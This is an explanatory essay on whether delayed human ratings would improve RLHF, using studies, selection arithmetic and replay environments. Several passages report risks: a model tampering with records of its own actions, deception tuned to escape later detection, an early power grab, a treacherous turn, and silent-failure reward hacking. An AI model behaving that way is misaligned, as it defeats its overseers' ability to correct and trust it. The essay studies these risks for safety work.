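Researchers can also test users instead of asking their opinion, as Carrell and West did with later grades. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies. In one, by Corbett and Tangen, a personalised conversation with an AI corrected more misconceptions about psychology than a textbook passage did, at least at first. Two months later, people in both groups still held fewer misconceptions than people who had been given a neutral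 conversation. In a classroom experiment, an AI tutor greatly improved students' practice work, but the researchers detected no corresponding gain in a later exam taken without it. A student who rated that tutor right after practice would have had good reason to rate it highly, but would not yet have known their exam result.

The table sorts the studies by what people could have learned before the later measurement.

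| Study | What people had learned by then | Time since the first rating or conversation | Later measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Buyers knew whether the product met the requirement | Minutes | Second rating of the same service |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Whatever followed from acting on the advice | Two to three weeks | Advice followed, mood and well-being |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Nothing from the researchers, perhaps something from daily life | One to four days | Ratings of new conversations |
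| Corbett and Tangen | Not the point of the study | Two months | Misconceptions |

Only the first row compares two ratings of the same service. It is good evidence that learning the outcome can change ratings a great deal, but it doesn't test the effect of delay, because the researchers supplied the outcome almost at once. None of the rows isolates the effect of time. To do that, a study would need to have people rate an old answer again after weeks in which they had learned nothing about how it turned out. The student studies suggest that most people would give much the same rating as before, though a 20-minute conversation may be easier to forget than a term with a teacher.

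## When would delayed ratings improve the training of AI?

Time alone changed ratings of teachers very little, but shoppers changed their ratings after reading one line about their purchase. Waiting should improve a rating if the results of an answer become visible in the meantime, the rater can trace them to that answer, and the model can't influence what the rater later sees or remembers. If any of these conditions fails, the delayed rating may be no better than the immediate one, and it can be worse.

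### Code, career advice and a false explanation

Suppose that in mid-January a model writes a program that bills customers and finds the next billing date by adding one to the month. The program passes its tests, and the programmer who asked for it gives it the highest rating. On 31 January, it tries to set the next billing date to 31 February and crashes. The error message points to the faulty line, and the project's history shows that the model wrote it, so the programmer has good reason to lower her rating. Collecting the rating a month later would help a great deal in this case.

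Delayed ratings help less if the model also wrote the code that reports errors. A program that quietly skips any bill it can't date would look better in February than one that crashes, though it may do more damage. Training on February's ratings would favour silent failures. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a more capable model. She suggests in the essay's *Appendices* that the model might break into the records of its own actions and correct its wrong predictions once it knew what had happened. She considers this more speculative than softer methods such as playing on raters' biases. A developer can make such tampering harder by immediately saving every answer in a place the model can't reach.

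Delayed ratings are less suited to career advice. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to retrain as a radiographer, takes its advice to do so, and five years later earns more but misses her old ward. She can't know how things would have gone if she had stayed. Good advice can also end badly through bad luck, and a rating given with hindsight may penalize the chatbot for it. If she has kept consulting the same chatbot, it could also have influenced her rating by telling her over the years that the move was a success.

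A company could learn what the nurse can't by giving two versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users and comparing their lives later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations in an outcome such as job satisfaction, it would need about 6,300 people per version. An improvement of that size is about the same as a good calculus professor's effect on grades at the Air Force Academy. A popular chatbot has enough users for this experiment, though no single teacher will have that many students. But the experiment would take several years to produce one comparison between two versions, whereas RLHF uses thousands of comparisons between answers.

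Raters never see the results of some answers. Suppose a student reads in a model's answer that heating a metal ring makes the hole smaller because the metal expands into it. This sounds convincing, but the hole actually grows along with the rest of the ring. The student never heats a ring, so a year later she remembers a clear explanation and gives it the same high rating, or a higher one if she has forgotten a doubt she had at the time.

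In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), the researcher Scott Emmons explains how RLHF can reward such answers. He and his colleagues put into mathematical form a plain-English definition of deception as causing a false belief in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their version requires that the person overestimates how well things went, and that the trained model makes her think better of the result than she would if the model had served her as well as possible.

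A physicist could correct the student's explanation in a minute, so a better-informed rater is more useful here than a later rating. Cotra describes a training scheme of this kind. A model answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, and people who know it is round judge its honesty. She thinks the scheme would stop some deception, but the model could still learn to satisfy the best-informed raters the company can find, even where those raters are wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, even the Church's best scholars would have marked down some true answers about the solar system.

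### Choosing the best of 1,000

The correlation of .83 between early and late class averages in California may not justify training AI on immediate ratings alone. Nobody had produced those teachers by searching for whatever scored best on the form, whereas a developer can have a model write 1,000 answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest rating.

To see what difference this makes, measure every rating in standard deviations from the average answer. If immediate ratings follow a normal curve, the best of 1,000 will on average score about 3.24. If immediate and delayed ratings are jointly normal, the winner's expected delayed rating is

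expected delayed rating = correlation × expected immediate rating of the winner

With a correlation of .83, the winner's expected delayed rating is .83 × 3.24, or about 2.7 standard deviations above average. That is about half a standard deviation below its immediate rating but still high, so choosing by the immediate rating works in this case.

Suppose the developer wants lasting value, such as how much a student still understands a year later, and this correlates at only .2 with the immediate rating. The same winner is then expected to be only 0.65 standard deviations better than an average answer, and about one time in four it is worse than average. A developer who checked the choice with delayed ratings would be falsely reassured, because the winner would score 2.7 standard deviations above average on them.

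If the immediate rating correlates at .83 with the delayed rating and at .2 with lasting value, the delayed rating's correlation with lasting value can be anywhere from about −.38 to .71. Choosing the best of 1,000 by the delayed rating would therefore change lasting value by between −1.2 and 2.3 standard deviations. Waiting could more than triple the gain from choosing by the immediate rating or turn it into a loss, and the developer can't tell which from the .83 correlation.

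This calculation assumes that the correlation is the same among the top-rated answers as among the rest. Strong selection can break that assumption by finding rare answers that score well for the wrong reason. Suppose one answer in 1,000 makes a false promise, which earns an immediate rating of 5 and a delayed rating of −2, and the ratings of the other answers follow the same pattern as before. The correlation across all answers is still .81. A researcher who compared the two ratings in a random sample of 100 answers would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no false promises. But the more answers the developer searches, the more likely the selected answer is to make a false promise.

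| Answers to choose from | Winner's expected delayed rating, no false promises | Winner's expected delayed rating, one false promise in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | −2.0 |

Training can make this worse, because it changes what the model writes next. If each round of training doubled the odds of a false promise, false promises would grow from one in 1,000 answers to about half of all answers after ten rounds. Something similar happened in the simulated shop when training used immediate feedback.

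The numbers in the table depend on how convincing the false promises are. If their immediate ratings were no higher than those of ordinary answers, choosing from more answers would do little harm. Mild selection is also fairly safe in this example, since choosing from 100 answers keeps most of the benefit. To check whether immediate ratings still work, a developer should collect delayed ratings for the answers that training now favours. A random sample of older answers, like the sample of 100 above, could easily miss the problem.

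### Honesty or patience?

Cotra points out that people often like quick fixes, such as diet pills and subprime loans, that leave them worse off in the long run. Raters who had lived with the results for a year would catch many of these. The imaginary company in her essay uses both immediate and later feedback, rewarding business advice partly for how promising it sounds and partly for how well things go when people act on it.

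Cotra still doubts that later feedback would make a very capable model honest. Suppose the company discovers in June that the model lied in March, and replaces the original reward with a large penalty. The company hopes to teach the model never to lie, but the model may learn only to avoid lies that people could later discover and penalise. It would then be maximising its reward after all revisions. If the company waited longer before settling the reward, the model's lies would only have to go undetected for longer. Cotra makes the same argument about a model that is caught trying to seize power too early. She thinks penalties "would likely select for patience".

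Her argument assumes a model that plans well and understands in detail how people train it, and a company that takes only basic precautions. In 2022 she thought existing models lacked the creativity and awareness of their own situation for this. But a less capable model could acquire a similar flaw without planning. If training removes only the faults that people notice within a year, the remaining faults will be those that take longer to notice.

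On the other hand, "don't lie" is a simpler rule than "don't lie unless the lie will hold for a year", and models might learn the simpler one. Cotra grants that this could happen if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but she expects people's blind spots to let deception earn much more. Delayed ratings would narrow that gap, because each kind of lie they exposed would earn less reward. Cotra would probably reply that even if only a few opportunities to deceive remained, the model's best strategy would still be to watch for them. How much delay helps therefore depends partly on whether models learn general rules or exceptions, which researchers can test.

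Developers could check whether training on delayed feedback merely postpones failures by keeping some late results out of training. For example, a company might train a coding model on faults that appear within three months and use later faults only to test it. Suppose that before this training, 1,000 programs have eight faults that appear within three months and four that appear in the following nine. If the figures fall to two and one, the model has probably learned to write better code. If they change to two and six, it has learned to write code that fails later. The test would not reveal faults that nobody ever notices.

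Cotra also lists an alternative that needs no waiting: raters could give rewards mainly for following honest procedures, whatever the results. For example, a reviewer could mark down the billing program in January for having no test of month-ends. This avoids punishing good advice for bad luck, but the reviewer must be able to recognise a good procedure, and she may miss faults that running the program for a month would expose.

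In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. His argument is about measurement rather than delay, so waiting helps only if things that are hard to measure today, such as whether a patient recovers, become easy to measure later. The student's understanding of the heated ring will be no easier to measure next year unless someone tests it.

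*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, a reply to Christiano, takes him to mean mainly that political and economic competition pushes people towards choices that are bad in the long term. Christiano answered that he meant that easily measured goals will become easier to pursue compared with other goals, so the people and organisations that pursue them will do better. He wasn't predicting stronger competition. If competition were the main problem, an agreement among developers to wait for delayed ratings could solve much of it. On Christiano's account, even a developer with no rivals would see its models improve faster at pleasing raters than at anything the raters couldn't measure.

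Some harms leave no time for a delayed rating. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes an approach in which people, perhaps with help from AI systems, judge a model's actions by "how much we expect to like their consequences". Raters are therefore already supposed to look ahead, but according to the post, consequences are hard to evaluate. The post also describes the danger of a "treacherous turn", in which a model that has behaved well suddenly starts causing trouble too quickly for anyone to detect or correct it. A developer can fix a billing error in February and train the model on it, but nobody can fix the harm and retrain the model after it has taken control of its own training.

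### Simulated outcomes

Simulation can provide hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. Liang and colleagues chose it partly because letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice just to collect their ratings would be difficult and ethically questionable. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator also removes one way a model could spoil a later rating.

Even if the chatbot can't influence the simulator, training can exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator's score for a piece of advice is the advice's true value plus an independent random error with the same variance. If the developer picks the best-scoring of 1,000 pieces of advice, on average half of its apparent advantage will be error. The simulator would still be very useful, because the chosen advice would be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. If the simulator has systematic errors, the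 chatbot might learn to repeat them. For example, a simulator built from the careers of people who graduated in 2010 might train it to keep recommending occupations that have since shrunk.

The simulated shop was an easy case because a table listed the products' features and the customer's requirement was fixed. A model simulating the nurse's next five years would have to predict her pay, her health, the future demand for radiographers and how much she would miss the ward. A simulator could also show the student a heated-ring experiment that she would never have done herself. This would help her only if the simulation correctly showed the hole growing, and a chatbot that simulates the outcomes of its own answers may well repeat its mistake.

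Developers could check a simulator against a small number of real outcomes. They should include the cases where it predicts the best results, because training will favour those. For slow outcomes such as careers, however, the check brings back the delay that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Scoring against events that have already happened

Recorded events can provide real outcomes quickly. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays several weeks of news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts to AI agents, which are models that act repeatedly without supervision. The replay's clock moves forward only when the agent waits, and the agent can see only what people could have seen at that point. All the data come from after 1 March 2026, later than the known end of the agents' training data, so the agents should not already know what happened.

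Two of the eight tasks give agents hindsight feedback. In one, the agent watches news and a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and tries to raise an alert before a price moves. In the other, it recommends Reddit posts it expects to become popular. The results of both appear within hours. A program scores them, so a persuasive explanation doesn't raise the score.

Jin and colleagues tried two ways of using this feedback, neither of which changed the underlying model. One gave the agent a daily summary of its past decisions and their results. The other started three copies of the agent, each day used only the decisions of the copy with the best record so far, and dropped the weaker copies on days two and seven. They tested both methods on two models, each with three ways of deciding when to wake up.

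For popular posts, selecting among copies improved the average score in all six combinations, in one case from 43.3 to 49.2 out of 100. On average the method cost 1.61 times as much. It seems to have worked by rejecting copies that picked up bad habits early and kept them. One agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while another that woke every six hours scored 38, and a few days of results were enough to tell such agents apart. The daily summaries helped in five of the six combinations, and their average gain was slightly larger, about 8 points against 7. But each combination had only three to six runs, and scores varied widely between runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

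For price movements, selection raised the score in three combinations and lowered it in the other three, and the summaries did little better. So even when results were quick, objective and easy to trace, agents did not reliably learn from them. This tested how agents use feedback while they work. Training a model's weights on the same outcomes might work better or worse.

The replay also prevents agents from influencing the results, because the events have already happened. An agent trained on live results might learn to create the outcomes it had predicted, since a recommendation can make a post popular and an alert can move a market if enough traders see it. But a replay only works for questions whose answers don't depend on what the agent does, such as whether a price rose in April. It can't show how the nurse would have fared if she had taken different advice.

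### The cost of waiting

Where no replay or good simulator exists, developers have to wait for the ratings, and models don't stay current for long. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capabilities index. At that pace, about seven other models would have led the index by the time users rated an answer a year later, and the company would be learning about the faults of a model it might no longer offer.

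The usefulness of delayed ratings depends on how quickly faults appear. If people found half of the remaining hidden faults in a model's code each month, they would have found about two-thirds of all the faults after seven weeks and about 98 per cent after six months. A company could then learn a good deal about the model's code while the model was still new, but it would learn almost nothing about the model's career advice in that time.

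Late ratings can still be useful after a company replaces a model, because the company can use the old answers and their outcomes to train the reward model for the next system. If people regretted a certain kind of medical advice last year, they would probably regret it from a new chatbot too. But a new model may mislead people in ways its predecessor never did, and the old ratings can't cover those. The more training changes a model's answers, the sooner the old feedback goes out of date.

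Delayed ratings are also scarcer. A user can give a thumbs-up in a second, but to get a rating six months later, the company has to find her, remind her of the answer and persuade her to reply. As with graduates, those who reply may differ from those who don't. For example, someone whose business failed after she followed a chatbot's advice may have closed her account. The company would also have to keep records of personal conversations for months, which users may reasonably dislike.

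A small number of delayed ratings can be more useful than a large number of immediate ones, because more ratings reduce random error but don't correct a mistake that most raters share. In the shopping experiment, another million immediate ratings might only have confirmed the tie between the two chatbots, but delayed ratings from about 35 people per chatbot would usually have been enough to detect the gap that appeared after people saw the outcomes.

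A developer could therefore train on immediate ratings in short stretches and collect delayed ratings for a random sample of the answers that training has made more common. If these were worse than the reward model predicted, the developer would correct the reward model before training further. Each correction would arrive weeks or months late, so the developer would have to train more slowly or accept that the model may get worse in the meantime. Competitors who don't wait would release new models sooner, and users comparing first impressions might well prefer them.
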